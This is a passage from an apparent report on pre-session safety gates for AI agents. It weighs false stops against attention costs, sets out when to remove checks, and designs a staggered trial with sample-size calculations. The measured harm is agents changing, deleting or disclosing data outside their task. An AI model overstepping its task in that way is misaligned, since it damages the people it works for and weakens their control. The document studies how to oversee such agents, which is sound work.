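Adding a check is an easy way for a company to show that it has responded to an incident. Suppose the overnight gate has eight criteria and the company adds one a month for two years, bringing the total to 32. If each criterion wrongly stops 0.5% of safe sessions, independently of the others, the share of safe sessions the gate stops will rise from about 4% to about 15%.

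People who do checks themselves also have to divide their attention among them. An engineer who spends five minutes on a list has about 38 seconds per item if there are eight items, and about nine seconds if there are 32. The evidence that longer lists reduce attention to each item is mostly indirect. For example, Anthropic's testers refused less often as prompts accumulated. An extra automated check adds only running time, maintenance and false stops.

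Before adding a check, the company should ask whether a check at the start of work could have found the hazard, and whether it could instead remove a permission. Extending an existing check, such as the credentials search, may also be enough.

There are good reasons to delete a check:

- An interlock now makes the harm impossible, and someone has tested the interlock.
- Another check catches the same planted hazards, including the difficult ones.
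- The check costs more than the harm it prevents, by the calculation given earlier.
- The tool or system it concerned no longer exists.

A gate can be worth keeping even if every check passes. A nightly test restore that has succeeded for three years is still worth running, because a single unusable backup could close the business.

If removing a check would at worst lead to wasted work, the company can try out the removal. For a few months, the check still runs and records its result but doesn't stop any sessions, and the company then reviews what happened in the sessions it would have stopped. This isn't safe for checks that prevent serious harm. For those, the company can safely test whether the remaining checks are sufficient by planting hazards. Giving each check an owner and a review date makes it less likely that the list will only grow.

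### A trial of start gates

Planted hazards measure whether a gate catches what it should, but not whether it prevents harm. To measure that, a group of companies could introduce the gate to one set of teams at a time, in random order, as the Norwegian hospital trial did with specialties. Suppose there are 120 teams in five sets of 24. No team uses the gate for the first two months. The first set then adopts it, and another set follows every two months, so all the teams use it in the last two months of the year.

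The main outcome could be any session in which the agent changed, deleted or disclosed something outside its task and someone had to repair the damage. Reviewers would judge each case from the request and a record of what the agent did, without seeing the gate's results, the team's name or the date, since any of these could reveal whether the team had the gate. The researchers should search system logs as well as incident reports for cases, because a team with a new gate may become more careful about reporting.

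To avoid the bias that distorted the Dutch checklist results, the analysis should count every task someone asked an agent to do, including those the gate stopped and those that bypassed it.

The number of tasks needed is roughly

*N* = 7.85 × *F* × *v* / *D*²

*D* is the difference between the harm rates with and without the gate, and *v* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) for those two rates. *F* depends on the design, and is 4 if half of all tasks are randomly assigned to the gate. For this staggered design, under the standard statistical model, *F* ranges from 7.5 if all teams have the same underlying risk to 12.9 if their risks differ greatly. The staggered design needs more tasks because the analysis has to separate the gate's effect from other changes during the year. As before, these numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

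| Harm without the gate | Reduction | Random assignment of single tasks | Staggered across teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tasks | Half | 9,300 | 17,500 to 30,000 |
| 1% of tasks | A third | 23,300 | 44,000 to 75,000 |
| 0.01% of tasks | Half | 942,000 | 1.8 to 3 million |

At 250 tasks per team, the 120 teams would provide 30,000 tasks in a year, just enough to detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%. A smaller effect is plausible, since a start gate can't catch hazards that arise overnight. The trial would need still more tasks if the gate affects some teams much more than others, or if the teams' risks change differently during the year.

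Assigning single tasks at random would require a much smaller trial, but engineers who had seen the gate find a token would probably remove similar tokens before their other tasks too. That would make the gate look less useful than it is.

Disasters such as the loss of a production database are too rare for a trial this size to measure the gate's effect on them. The trial would have to measure smaller harms instead, and a gate that prevents many of those might do little to prevent the worst ones. The researchers could plant hazards in both groups to see whether the gate at least catches the conditions that lead to disasters.

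No company should knowingly let an agent start with a credential that can delete its live data just to provide a comparison. If the gate finds such a credential, the session should stop in every team, so the trial would test only the gate's other checks. An independent group should check every month whether the stops are causing harm, as the researchers did in the Philadelphia drug-alert trial, and should be able to end the trial early.
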